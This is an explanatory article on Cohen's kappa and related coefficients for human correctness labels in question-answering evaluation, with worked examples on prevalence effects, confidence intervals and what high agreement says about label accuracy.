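# Cohen's kappa for human correctness labels in question answering: what high agreement does and does not establish

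## Correctness labels and the calculation of kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who sort the same items into the same set of categories. It equals 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Many papers multiply it by 100. In research on question answering, where a computer system receives a question and replies in its own words, the items are the system's answers and the categories are usually "correct" and "incorrect". A person's judgment of an answer is called a correctness label. Researchers use these labels to score systems and to test automatic graders. Often a second person labels some of the same answers, and the researchers report kappa between the two as evidence that the labels are good.

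How much evidence high agreement provides depends on what the two people had to judge and how kappa is calculated from their labels.

### Why people grade the answers

A question-answering dataset stores each question with one or more reference answers that count as correct. The traditional grading method is exact match, in which a program checks whether the system's answer is the same string of characters as a reference answer. This is tolerable for answers of one or two words and poor for anything longer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, whom a system can correctly call "Messi" or "Leo Messi" and get no credit.

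The same paper introduced EVOUNA, a dataset of answers from five systems to questions from two older collections, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TriviaQA (quiz questions). The researchers labelled the answers by hand. On the Natural Questions part, FiD, a system that reads retrieved passages, scored 59.2% by exact match and 68.9% by the human labels. For the chatbots, the researchers used a looser rule that accepts any answer containing a reference answer, but GPT-4 still scored lower by that rule (61.8%) than by the human labels (78.8%).

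The program's mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers. In a pilot with 141 answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people judged correct, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The looser containment rule reduced the rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

LLM judges, language models that grade answers in place of a person, now do much of this grading, and they are usually checked against human labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) treats EVOUNA's labels from 2023 as the known outcome for each question, and reports that an LLM judge with access to the reference answers agreed with those labels on 95.1% of 24,785 answers. If a human label is wrong, a judge that grades that answer correctly is therefore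 counted as wrong.

### Agreement with a reference, and truth

EVOUNA's annotators had to decide whether an answer was correct "according to the question and golden answers", where "golden answers" means reference answers. Their labels are therefore reference-based, recording whether an answer agrees with the reference answer, whereas a fact-based label records whether the answer is true regardless of the reference. The two kinds of label usually agree, but the EVOUNA paper includes a case in which they probably differ.

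For the question "where do the greasers live in the outsiders?", about a gang in S. E. Hinton's novel, the reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". FiD gave exactly this answer, and the annotator marked it correct. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT named the East Side of town but not the city, and the annotator marked both incorrect. Bing Chat named both the East Side and Tulsa, and the annotator marked its answer correct.

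An annotator checking the novel could well have marked all three correct. A reader who asks where one gang lives may even prefer the neighbourhood to the city. An annotator comparing the answers with "Tulsa, Oklahoma" has good reason to reject the two that never mention Tulsa. The two could disagree without either being careless, because one is judging whether an answer fits the novel and the other whether it matches "Tulsa, Oklahoma".

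Annotators can also agree on labels that don't match the facts. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose reference answers were malformed or plainly not what the question asked for, but they kept questions whose reference answers were merely false and graded systems against those answers. One of their examples of a factual error is the reference answer "film" to the question "was star wars a book or a movie first?" Under the guidelines, two conscientious annotators will agree in marking "film" correct and "book" incorrect.

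Fact-based labels take much longer to produce than labels based on a short list of reference answers, which is probably one reason why reference-based labels are common. Feng and colleagues' annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. They counted an answer as correct if it answered what was asked without a material factual error. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read each response, inspected candidate evidence, and recorded the web address and passage behind every verdict. Verifying a claim from scratch cost about 7.50 US dollars.

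In measurement theory, reliability is the extent to which a labelling procedure gives the same labels when other annotators repeat it. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call this reproducibility and consider it arguably the strongest kind of reliability and the most feasible to test. Validity is the extent to which the labels measure what their makers say they measure, which here is correctness.

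Labels must be reliable to be valid. If two annotators keep disagreeing, at least one of them is wrong, or the categories do not suit the material. But as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, "achieving good agreement cannot ensure validity", because two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. When both annotators give the same wrong label to an answer, this shared error is counted as an agreement like any other in the calculation of kappa.

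A label's validity also depends on what it is used to claim. The Star Wars labels accurately record agreement with the reference answer, but they are a poor record of what is true. Wang and colleagues wanted their labels to record both. They describe their work as aligning responses with the gold standard answers "and assessing their factual correctness".

### From the table to kappa

Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 200 answers, with the following result.

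| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| **A: incorrect** | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| **Total for B** | 126 | 74 | 200 |

They agree on 120 + 64 = 184 answers. The observed agreement, the share of answers that both label the same way, is 184/200 = 0.92.

Observed agreement is easy to misread because it can be high even when one rater gives every item the same label. The statistician Martin Bland illustrates this in *Measurement in Health and Disease* with invented data on 100 items. Observer A answers "no" to 80 of them. Observer B agrees with A on 10 of the "yes" items and 70 of the "no" items, while Observer C answers "no" to everything. B and C both agree with A on 80% of the items, although C's answers don't distinguish between items at all. Similarly, a grader who marks every answer correct will agree 80% of the time with a careful colleague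 who accepts 80% of the answers.

Kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement. That is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept their own rate of "correct" labels but assigned them independently of the other. In the table, A's rate is 130/200 = 0.65 and B's is 126/200 = 0.63. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Both label an answer correct by chance: 0.65 × 0.63 = 0.4095.
- Both label it incorrect by chance: 0.35 × 0.37 = 0.1295.
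- Chance agreement is the sum, 0.539.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached, divided by the agreement beyond chance that was there to reach:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.539) / (1 − 0.539) = 0.381 / 0.461 ≈ 0.83

Chance alone would produce about 108 agreements in 200, leaving room for 92 more. The annotators agreed on 76 more than chance would produce, so kappa is 76/92, or about 0.83. In Bland's data, the same calculation gives 0.37 for A and B and exactly 0 for A and C.

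Kappa ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when two people agree less often than expected by chance. It is lower than the observed agreement unless agreement is perfect. The kappa here is 0.83 (83 when multiplied by 100), which would count as "very good" on a widely used scale, though such scales are conventions.

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two imaginary annotators who label answers correct at the same rates as A and B but know nothing about the answers. It does not estimate how often A and B guessed, and nothing in the table suggests that they guessed on any answers, let alone 108. Kappa also reduces the table's four counts to one number, so a reader who sees only "κ = 0.83" cannot tell that A was slightly more lenient than B or that they disagreed on 16 answers. Readers can work out both if the paper prints the table.

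### What the size of the sample does

Two hundred answers are a sample, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different kappa. A simple formula for the standard error in large samples, which Bland also uses, is

SE(κ) = √[ p(1 − p) / (n(1 − pₑ)²) ]

where p is the observed agreement, pₑ the chance agreement and n the number of answers. For the table it gives √[0.92 × 0.08 / (200 × 0.461²)] ≈ 0.042. The 95% interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.74 to 0.91.

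This formula comes from Cohen's original paper and is, strictly, wrong. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) traced the mistake to contradictory assumptions and derived a replacement. In the numerical examples they studied, the old formula overestimated the variance, so its intervals were too wide. In their example with 200 cases, three categories and a kappa of 0.43, the correction reduces the standard error from 0.062 to 0.054. For the two-by-two table above, it reduces the standard error from 0.0416 to 0.0415, a negligible difference.

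The sample size matters far more. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. With the same proportions in every cell, the interval would look like this:

| Answers labelled twice | Disagreements | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.66 to 0.99 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.74 to 0.91 |
| 500 | 40 | 0.77 to 0.88 |

The kappa estimate from the 200 answers is above 0.80, but its interval extends well below that, so researchers could not use it to claim that kappa exceeds 0.80. With these proportions, they would need about 1,900 answers labelled twice to raise the lower end of the interval above 0.80. EVOUNA's agreement figures are based on 500 answers for each system and question collection, which is a large sample for such a check but still leaves a margin of several points at this level of agreement.

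The top row of the table is somewhat unreliable, because Bland's condition for the formula is that agreements and disagreements each number more than about five, and 50 answers yield only four disagreements. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) cites simulation work on weighted kappa, a version of the statistic that treats some disagreements as worse than others. That work puts the minimum sample for an interval at 16 times the square of the number of categories, which is 64 items for yes-or-no labels. The paper also describes a method based on a goodness-of-fit test that performs better in small samples. The simple formula fails when the annotators never disagree, because the standard error is then zero and the interval is the single point 1.00, even though the annotators could still disagree on further answers.

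Some papers report instead that kappa differs significantly from zero. Hayes and Krippendorff regard this test as irrelevant to reliability, which seems right, because trained annotators following the same instructions will nearly always agree more often than chance would predict. Users of the labels need to know whether the remaining disagreement is small enough to tolerate, and the lower end of the interval helps them judge that.

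These intervals describe how kappa would vary if A and B labelled other answers of the same kind. They do not account for a change of annotators. If C and D did the labelling instead, kappa might differ by more than the interval suggests, and one pair's table contains no information about how much.

### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Correcting agreement for chance in this way slightly predates kappa. Scott (1955), in *Reliability of Content Analysis*, published a coefficient now called pi for researchers who sort texts into categories. Cohen (1960) introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. Both coefficients use the formula given above and differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Scott's pi assumes that both annotators share one rate of "correct" labels and estimates it by pooling their labels, which gives 256 out of 400 in the table,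 or 0.64. Cohen's kappa uses a separate rate for each annotator.

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles more than two annotators by calculating the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio trace a long confusion to this mismatch. Jean Carletta persuaded computational linguists to report "kappa" in 1996, but she in effect gave them Fleiss' definition. A "kappa" in a language technology paper may therefore be Cohen's or Fleiss', and the reader sometimes has to check the formula.

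Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes it as usable wherever two or more methods of generating data are applied to the same objects. It can be used with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. For two annotators and yes-or-no labels, it differs from Scott's pi only by a small correction for sample size.

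The choice among these coefficients has caused more argument than the differences in their values seem to justify. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cohen's kappa as a measure of reliability. They argue that because it calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, it penalises annotators for using each category at the same rate as each other and lets systematic disagreement inflate the result. Artstein and Poesio think this paradox is less serious than it sounds, because observed and chance agreement come from the same labels and do not vary independently. They say pi and alpha measure agreement among arbitrary annotators, while kappa measures agreement among the particular people who did the work.

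On that reading, Hayes and Krippendorff have the stronger argument in principle, because reliability concerns what other annotators would do. In practice, the choice of coefficient rarely matters when agreement is high. For the 200 answers, kappa, pi and alpha are all 0.83 and differ only in the fourth decimal place. If A had been the more lenient annotator in all 16 disagreements, kappa would have risen from 0.826 to 0.828.

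### Conditions for using the statistic

According to Banerjee and colleagues, Cohen assumed that two annotators independently classify the same items into mutually exclusive categories that cover every case. Each of these conditions can fail when annotators grade answers.

The formula requires only that A and B label the same answers, but the standard error also requires the answers to be independent of one another. Studies can break this condition if they pool several systems' answers to the same question in one table. If A and B interpret the reference answer "Tulsa, Oklahoma" differently, they may disagree about three systems' answers, and the table will count this one disagreement three times. Banerjee and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medicine, where doctors examine both eyes of each patient. Treating the eyes as unrelated cases can make the confidence interval for kappa too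 narrow.

Two categories do not always cover every case, particularly when the labels are fact-based. Of the 400 answers to fresh questions that Feng and colleagues had annotators label, 16 were neither correct nor incorrect, because the system had abstained or the annotators could not determine the truth. The proportion was much larger in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, where annotators found too little evidence to decide 559 of 1,913 claims and judged another 175 impossible to evaluate as true or false. Researchers may give such items their own category or leave them out. Leaving them out is likely to raise kappa, since they are often the items people find hard, so readers need to know which the researchers did.

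Independent work means that A and B do not confer, see each other's labels, or revise their own after a discussion. Most studies later settle disagreements through adjudication, usually by a third person, but kappa has to be calculated from the labels before adjudication. In the definition of chance agreement, "independent" has a different meaning. It describes imaginary annotators whose labels are statistically unrelated. Real annotators should not be independent in that sense, because they label the same answers.

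Two people who work separately can still make related mistakes. A and B may both trust the same false reference answer, or share the same wrong belief about where the greasers live. Each answer they both mislabel as a result goes into one of the two agreeing cells of the table.

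## What a figure above 80 means at different rates of correct answers

A reported agreement of "80" between two annotators may mean that they gave the same label to 80% of the answers, or that their kappa was 0.80, multiplied by 100. A kappa of 0.80 is a much stronger result, and 80% agreement on yes-or-no labels can never produce it. The agreement needed for a kappa of 0.80 depends on the prevalence, which is the share of answers that the annotators label correct.

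### 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.80

If A and B agree on 80 of 100 answers, kappa can range from −0.11 to 0.62. It is −0.11 if they both accept 80 and each rejects 10 that the other accepts, which makes chance agreement 0.82. It is 0.62 if they both accept 40, both reject 40, and A alone accepts the remaining 20, which lowers chance agreement to 0.48.

To find how much agreement a kappa of 0.80 needs, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of disagreement:

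κ = 1 − D / E

D is the share of answers on which the annotators disagree, and E is the share on which they would disagree by chance. If both annotators label a share p of the answers correct, E is 2p(1 − p). A kappa of 0.80 means D is one fifth of E. E shrinks as p moves away from one half.

| Share labelled correct | Chance agreement | Agreement needed for κ = 0.80 | Disagreements allowed in 500 answers | κ if agreement is 90% |
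|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 90.0% | 50 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 93.6% | 32 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 96.4% | 18 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 98.1% | 9 | −0.05 |

A kappa of 0.80 can mean that annotators disagreed on one answer in ten or on one in fifty, depending on the share of answers they labelled correct. For the same reason, 90% agreement can give a kappa of 0.80 or one below zero.

Kappa depends on the share of answers that are correct, so it is hard to compare between systems of different quality. In the Natural Questions part of EVOUNA, people accepted 68.9% of FiD's answers and 78.8% of GPT-4's. With 500 answers from each system, two annotators could disagree on 42 of FiD's answers and still reach a kappa of 0.80, but on only 33 of GPT-4's. Equally careful annotators may therefore get a lower kappa on the better system, even if its answers were no harder to grade.

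Estimates of kappa also become less precise as the labels become more unbalanced. With 500 answers and a kappa of 0.80, the simple standard error gives a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.85 when half the answers are correct, and 0.67 to 0.93 when 95% are correct. At 95%, each annotator rejects only about 25 answers, so kappa depends heavily on whether they reject the same ones.

### The two paradoxes

Statisticians have argued about this behaviour for decades. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*, an article on two-by-two tables, credits the observation to Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), who described two paradoxes. When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though the annotators agree on nearly everything. Kappa can also be higher when the annotators use the labels at different rates than when they use them at similar rates.

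*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example of the prevalence effect. Two raters sort 125 cases into positive and negative. Both call 118 cases positive, one rater alone calls five positive, the other alone calls two positive, and they never agree that a case is negative. Observed agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.029 and Cohen's kappa is −0.023. The raters disagreed on 5.6% of cases, slightly more than the 5.5% expected by chance from two people labelling at the same rates.

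Gwet also shows this effect in a simple model where each rater recognises positive and negative cases equally well and the raters' mistakes are unrelated. Their observed agreement is then the same at every prevalence, but kappa is highest when the cases split evenly and falls to zero as either category disappears, even though the raters remain equally accurate.

Two pairs of annotators illustrate the effect of different labelling rates. Each pair agrees on 70 of 100 answers. In the first pair, each annotator accepts 75 answers, and kappa is 0.20. In the second, one annotator accepts 65 answers and the other 35, so the same annotator accepts every answer they disagree on. Kappa is 0.45, although their scores for the system would be 30 points apart.

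Both paradoxes follow from the chance disagreement E. If m is the average of the two annotators' rates and d the difference between them, then

E = 2m(1 − m) + d²/2

Kappa rises with E when D stays the same. The first term of E is largest when m is one half, and the second grows as the annotators' acceptance rates move further apart. Most of the gap in the example comes from the first term. Two annotators who each accepted 50 answers and agreed on 70 would have a kappa of 0.40, and the 30-point difference in their rates adds only 0.05. At the levels of agreement that papers usually report, unequal rates affect kappa much less than prevalence does.

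*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case of high agreement with low kappa. The researchers asked eleven language models who deserved credit for disputed inventions such as the radio, and had two of the eleven code the answers, though neither coded its own. On the other nine models' answers, the coders agreed 97.0% of the time about whether an answer named a single inventor as settled fact, but kappa was only 0.60. The researchers attribute the low kappa to how few answers did this (4.6%). On a finer three-level scale, the same coders agreed on just 79.1% of answers, and kappa was 0.61. A reader given only the two kappas would think the coders had done equally well on both tasks. The coders agreed on 98.4% of decisions about which inventors an answer named, where neither label was rare, and kappa was 0.95.

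In a more extreme case, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used a language model to annotate how AI agents had reasoned through scientific tasks. The model labelled each step, for instance as a hypothesis or a test, and drew links between steps. Three experts independently marked its annotations of 25 agent runs correct or incorrect. They agreed on 92.6% of 2,492 paired judgments, with a kappa of 0.067. One pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 step labels, with a kappa of −0.006.

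### Close agreement and different scores

High observed agreement can also hide large errors in scores. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), eleven language models and two string-matching rules graded nine language models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions, and their labels were compared with human ones. Graders with more than 90% agreement could still give the model being graded a score more than 10 points away from the human score. When Scott's pi was above 0.80, the gap was at most 5 points.

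Two graders' scores on the same answers cannot differ by more than the share of answers on which the graders disagree. A judge that agrees with people on over 90% of one system's answers must therefore score that system within 10 points of the human score, so the finding about 90% agreement is impossible on a single set of answers. The agreement figures are presumably averages over the nine exam-takers, while the gap is for one of them. A judge can have high average agreement and still grade one system badly. Thakur and colleagues do find that a judge's error can vary greatly between exam-takers. The small model Gemma 2B, for example, sometimes scored them above the human figure and sometimes far below it.

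The size of the gap in one system's score depends on whether the judge's disagreements cancel out. If a judge wrongly rejects 20 answers and wrongly accepts 20, the score is unchanged, but if it wrongly rejects 40 and accepts none, the score falls by 40 answers. Neither observed agreement nor a chance-corrected coefficient distinguishes these cases, although a coefficient above 0.80 does limit the gap. Scott's pi of 0.80 requires at least 90% agreement at any prevalence, so the gap can be at most 10 points.

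Graders well below that level may still rank systems correctly, for example if they are equally strict with all of them. The containment rule, which accepts any answer that includes a reference answer, had a pi of only 0.64, and the language model Mistral 7B had 0.66. Their rankings of the nine exam-takers had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human ranking, as high as that of GPT-4 Turbo, whose labels agreed much better with the human labels.

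The human labels in this study were unusually consistent. Three people labelled 1,200 answers, and on average each matched the majority vote on 98.5% of them, with a pi of 0.962. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises these figures. When one person dissents, two of the three still match the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. The reported numbers imply about 97.0% agreement between pairs and a pi of roughly 0.92. These are still high, but agreement with a majority vote is not directly comparable to agreement between two people.

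Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an earlier version of their paper, then switched to Scott's pi because of theoretical objections to kappa. The switch does not avoid the prevalence problem, because pi also falls towards zero or below it at extreme prevalence.

### Adjusted coefficients

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, sets chance agreement to one half, as if both annotators used the two labels equally often. For yes-or-no labels, it equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so a PABAK of 0.80 means 90% agreement, whatever the prevalence. Gwet gives the same quantity under an older name, Holley and Guilford's G-index (1964). Because PABAK only rescales observed agreement, it adds no evidence to it. Ríos-García and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.853 beside their kappa of 0.067 and say it confirms that disagreements are rare, but it shows nothing beyond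 their observed agreement of 92.6%.

Gwet's own proposal, AC1, still corrects for chance but calculates the correction differently. Gwet assumes that raters guess on some cases and know the answer to the rest, so they agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses. A guess produces agreement half the time. The rate of guessing can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it as 4m(1 − m), where m is again the average rate of positive labels. This is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Chance agreement is half of this, or 2m(1 − m). If annotators accept 90% of answers, AC1 subtracts 0.18 for chance, while Scott's pi subtracts 0.82. In the example with 125 cases, AC1 is 0.94.

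Gwet justifies the approximation by arguing that if a trait is known to be very rare or very common, an even split of ratings would suggest a lot of guessing. That is plausible, but AC1 also relies on the reverse, that lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing. Yet an annotator who accepts every answer without reading it produces the most lopsided labels possible. The mathematical case for AC1 also assumes that raters are always right when they do not guess. This rules out two annotators confidently giving the same wrong label, so AC1 is no better than kappa at detecting shared errors.

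Researchers can also report agreement separately for each label, without correcting for chance. Agreement on "incorrect" is twice the number of answers that both annotators rejected, divided by their total number of rejections. It estimates how often one annotator rejects an answer that the other rejects. The table below compares these measures for three pairs of annotators who each label 200 answers. The first row uses the worked example from the discussion of calculating kappa.

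| Pair of annotators | Both accept / disagree / both reject | Observed agreement | κ | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on "correct" | Agreement on "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 120 / 16 / 64 | 92% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 94% | 89% |
| Each accepts 90% | 176 / 8 / 16 | 96% | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 98% | 80% |
| One accepts everything | 190 / 10 / 0 | 95% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 97% | 0% |

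AC1 is 0.95 both for the pair of annotators who mostly reject the same answers and for the pair in which one annotator never rejects any. PABAK is nearly the same for the two pairs. Kappa and agreement on "incorrect" both distinguish them, and agreement on "incorrect" is easier to explain to a reader.

### Is a low kappa a defect or a warning?

Gwet argues that kappa and pi estimate chance agreement badly when prevalence is extreme, and considers a coefficient near zero a clear failure when raters agree on 94.4% of cases. Ríos-García and colleagues likewise describe kappa as deflated in their own data, and Guey and colleagues write that their kappa of 0.60 reflects rarity "rather than disagreement".

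Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, where three language models judged a medical chatbot's answers to mental health questions. One label recorded whether an answer suggested laboratory tests or a specialist, which few answers did. On this label, two of the judges, Llama and Olmo, agreed on 97.58% of answers, but their kappa was 0.000. The researchers conclude that the judges do not agree on which answers should get the label.

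Their other figures support that reading and suggest that the cause was Llama giving every answer the same label. Llama also had a kappa of 0.000 with the third judge, Qwen, at 96.22% agreement. If Llama never used the rare label, then Olmo must have used it on 2.42% of answers and Qwen on 3.78%. Those rates, with the 96.24% agreement reported between Olmo and Qwen, give a kappa of 0.375, which is exactly the published value. An adjusted coefficient would have been high enough to make Llama look like an excellent judge.

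Reconstructing the experts' labels in the same way makes their near-zero kappas look less like an artefact. On 433 links between reasoning steps, one expert rejected 56 and another rejected only one, which was not among the 56. They agreed on 86.8% of the links and had a PABAK of 0.737, but they clearly had different ideas of what counts as an error. The pair with 98.8% agreement on step labels rejected three and two of the 415 labels, with no overlap. An expert who approved every label without reading it would have agreed with each of them more often than the two agreed with each other.

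These results follow from the algebra of kappa, which comes close to the annotators' agreement on the rarer label when the other label dominates. In the study of disputed inventions, 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.60 imply that when one coder said an answer named a single inventor as settled fact, the other coder said so about 62% of the time. Overall agreement could be so high because such answers were rare, but 62% is still not good agreement on the label the researchers were studying.

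When most answers are correct, a low kappa usually indicates that the rare label is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the labels as a whole are. If researchers only want to know what share of a system's answers is correct, a kappa of zero hardly matters when two annotators disagree on 1.2% of answers, because their estimates can differ by at most 1.2 percentage points. The same labels are nearly useless for testing whether an LLM judge catches wrong answers, since that requires knowing which answers are wrong. As systems improve, "incorrect" becomes the rare label, and it is often the label researchers care about most.

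Gwet's side is right that a low kappa does not prove the annotators were careless. One annotator rejected three answers and the other rejected two, which is too few to show whether two experts would recognise the same errors. A larger sample of wrong answers might show that they do, but until someone collects one, the 98.8% agreement is only weak evidence of it.

### Where the cut-offs come from

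Many papers interpret kappa with a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, values below 0 are poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1.00 almost perfect. A kappa "above 80" falls in the top band, which probably explains some of the figure's appeal.

Landis and Koch offer no evidence for the divisions. They introduce the labels to keep their vocabulary consistent, call the divisions "clearly arbitrary", and present them as useful benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, one neurologist in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. The two neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The kappas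 for exact agreement were about 0.21 and 0.30, far below the band above 0.80 that later authors most like to cite.

Moving from four classes to two also changes what the kappa bands mean. With four equally common classes, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.80 requires 85% agreement. With two equally common classes, chance agreement is 50%, so the same kappa requires 90% agreement.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter, and he gives more of a reason for them. According to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, his 2019 advice is that researchers should aim for an alpha of 1, reject data below 0.667, and in most cases treat data as reliable from 0.800. The threshold should depend on how the results will be used, and should be higher if an error could endanger someone's life. This links the threshold to how serious an error would be,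 but does not explain why the ordinary thresholds should be 0.667 and 0.800.

ATLAS.ti adds that, at an alpha of 0.800, annotators have coded 80% of the data better than they would have by chance. This can be understood by imagining annotators who agree on 80% of answers and label the rest at random. If they accept half the answers, they will agree on half of the random ones and reach 90% agreement overall. If they accept 90%, they will reach 96.4%. These figures match those in the table for a kappa of 0.80. Because the 80% describes imaginary annotators, it does not show that 80% of the labels in a real dataset are correct.

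Papers also often cite McHugh's 2012 article on kappa in a medical journal. Liu and colleagues cite it for an "industry standard" of at least 0.60 for strong agreement, and in a footnote for the observation that 0.80 is the minimum in many texts. A kappa of 0.60 is only moderate on the Landis and Koch scale.

The pair in the table who each accept 90% of answers have a kappa of 0.78. That is strong by the 0.60 standard, substantial by Landis and Koch's scale, and just below the level at which Krippendorff would usually call data reliable. If half the answers had been wrong and the annotators had still agreed on 96%, their kappa would have been 0.92, which meets all three standards.

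## What agreement between two annotators can say about accuracy

Researchers who report a kappa above 0.80 usually want readers to conclude that nearly all the labels are right. Under one set of assumptions about how annotators make mistakes, readers can calculate accuracy, the share of an annotator's labels that are right, from kappa. But two people's labels provide very little evidence about how annotators make mistakes.

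### Accuracy when mistakes are unrelated

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and A and B each label a share q of them rightly, doing equally well on correct and incorrect answers. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that A is no more likely to mislabel an answer because B has mislabelled it. They agree when both are right, which has probability q², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². Each accepts half the answers, so chance agreement is one half, and

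κ = 2[q² + (1 − q)²] − 1 = (2q − 1)²

Solving for accuracy gives q = (1 + √κ)/2. A kappa of 0.80 implies an accuracy of about 94.7%, and 0.90 implies 97.4%. Sampling error changes these estimates only a little. With 500 answers and a kappa of 0.80, the 95% interval for accuracy is 93.3% to 96.1%.

If the assumptions hold, kappa understates annotators' accuracy. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, calculated kappa for pairs of diagnosticians whose errors are unrelated. If both are right about 80% of the patients with a disorder and 80% of those without it, their kappa is only 0.36 when half the patients have the disorder. That is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, and Uebersax warns that a researcher who relied on the scale could discard a useful procedure. The accuracy implied by a given kappa also changes with the share of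 answers that are correct. If that share is 90%, a kappa of 0.80 implies an accuracy of 97.9%.

Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, likewise conclude that kappa can indicate validity "under certain circumstances". They use "validity" in an epidemiological sense, to mean that errors in recording a yes-or-no characteristic do not distort its estimated association with a disease. They caution that errors in the two measurements may not be independent.

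Test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, contains a more general rule that reliability caps validity. It treats an observed score as a true value plus an error and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true values (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026, *From Ground Truth to Measurement*). If the errors are unrelated to everything else, the correlation between the scores and any outside standard cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. In the favourable case above, kappa is the correlation between A's labels and B's, and 2q − 1 is the correlation between either annotator's labels and the truth. At a kappa of 0.80, the correlation with the truth is √0.80, or 0.89, which equals the cap.

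The labels reach the cap because the truth is the only thing that makes A and B agree. If A and B also agree for other reasons, such as a shared misconception, their labels' correlation with the truth can be far lower.

A simpler upper limit on accuracy requires no assumptions about errors. When A and B disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy is at most one minus half their disagreement rate. If they agree on 90% of answers, their average accuracy is at most 95%. It could be as low as 5%, because they could both be wrong on every answer where they agree.

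### The same kappa with shared errors

The web page *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* describes two observers who both say yes to 45 of 100 items, both say no to 45, and disagree on the other ten, with each saying yes to five. Their kappa is 0.80. Two very different pairs of annotators can produce the same table scaled up to 1,000 answers.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 897 | 700 |
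| Both wrong | 3 | 200 |
| One right, one wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 94.7% | 75% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the pair with shared errors, A and B accept the same 100 wrong answers and reject the same 100 right ones. The four counts in the agreement table are the same for both pairs, so any coefficient calculated from them, chance-corrected or not, is also the same.

False reference answers can produce this pattern even when the annotators are careful. Suppose A and B each apply the references with 94.7% accuracy and make mistakes independently, but labels based on the references are wrong for 20% of the answers. If half the answers are still correct according to the references, kappa remains 0.80, but only 76.8% of each annotator's labels are true. The formula's 94.7% would be a good estimate of how well A and B follow the references, but it would overstate how often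 their labels are true.

Annotators can also share errors because some answers are harder to judge than others. Uebersax gives the example of patients who each have a 0.7 chance of a positive diagnosis. The probability that two diagnosticians both diagnose such a patient is 0.49. If half the patients instead have a 0.5 chance and half a 0.9 chance, the average is still 0.7, but the probability of two positive diagnoses rises to 0.53. Even without conferring or copying, the diagnosticians tend to miss the same patients because those patients are hard to diagnose.

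The effect on kappa has a simple form. Let a be the probability that an annotator labels a particular answer rightly, and let it vary from one answer to another. If half the labels are "correct" and A and B are equally skilled, then

κ = (2q − 1)² + 4 × Var(a)

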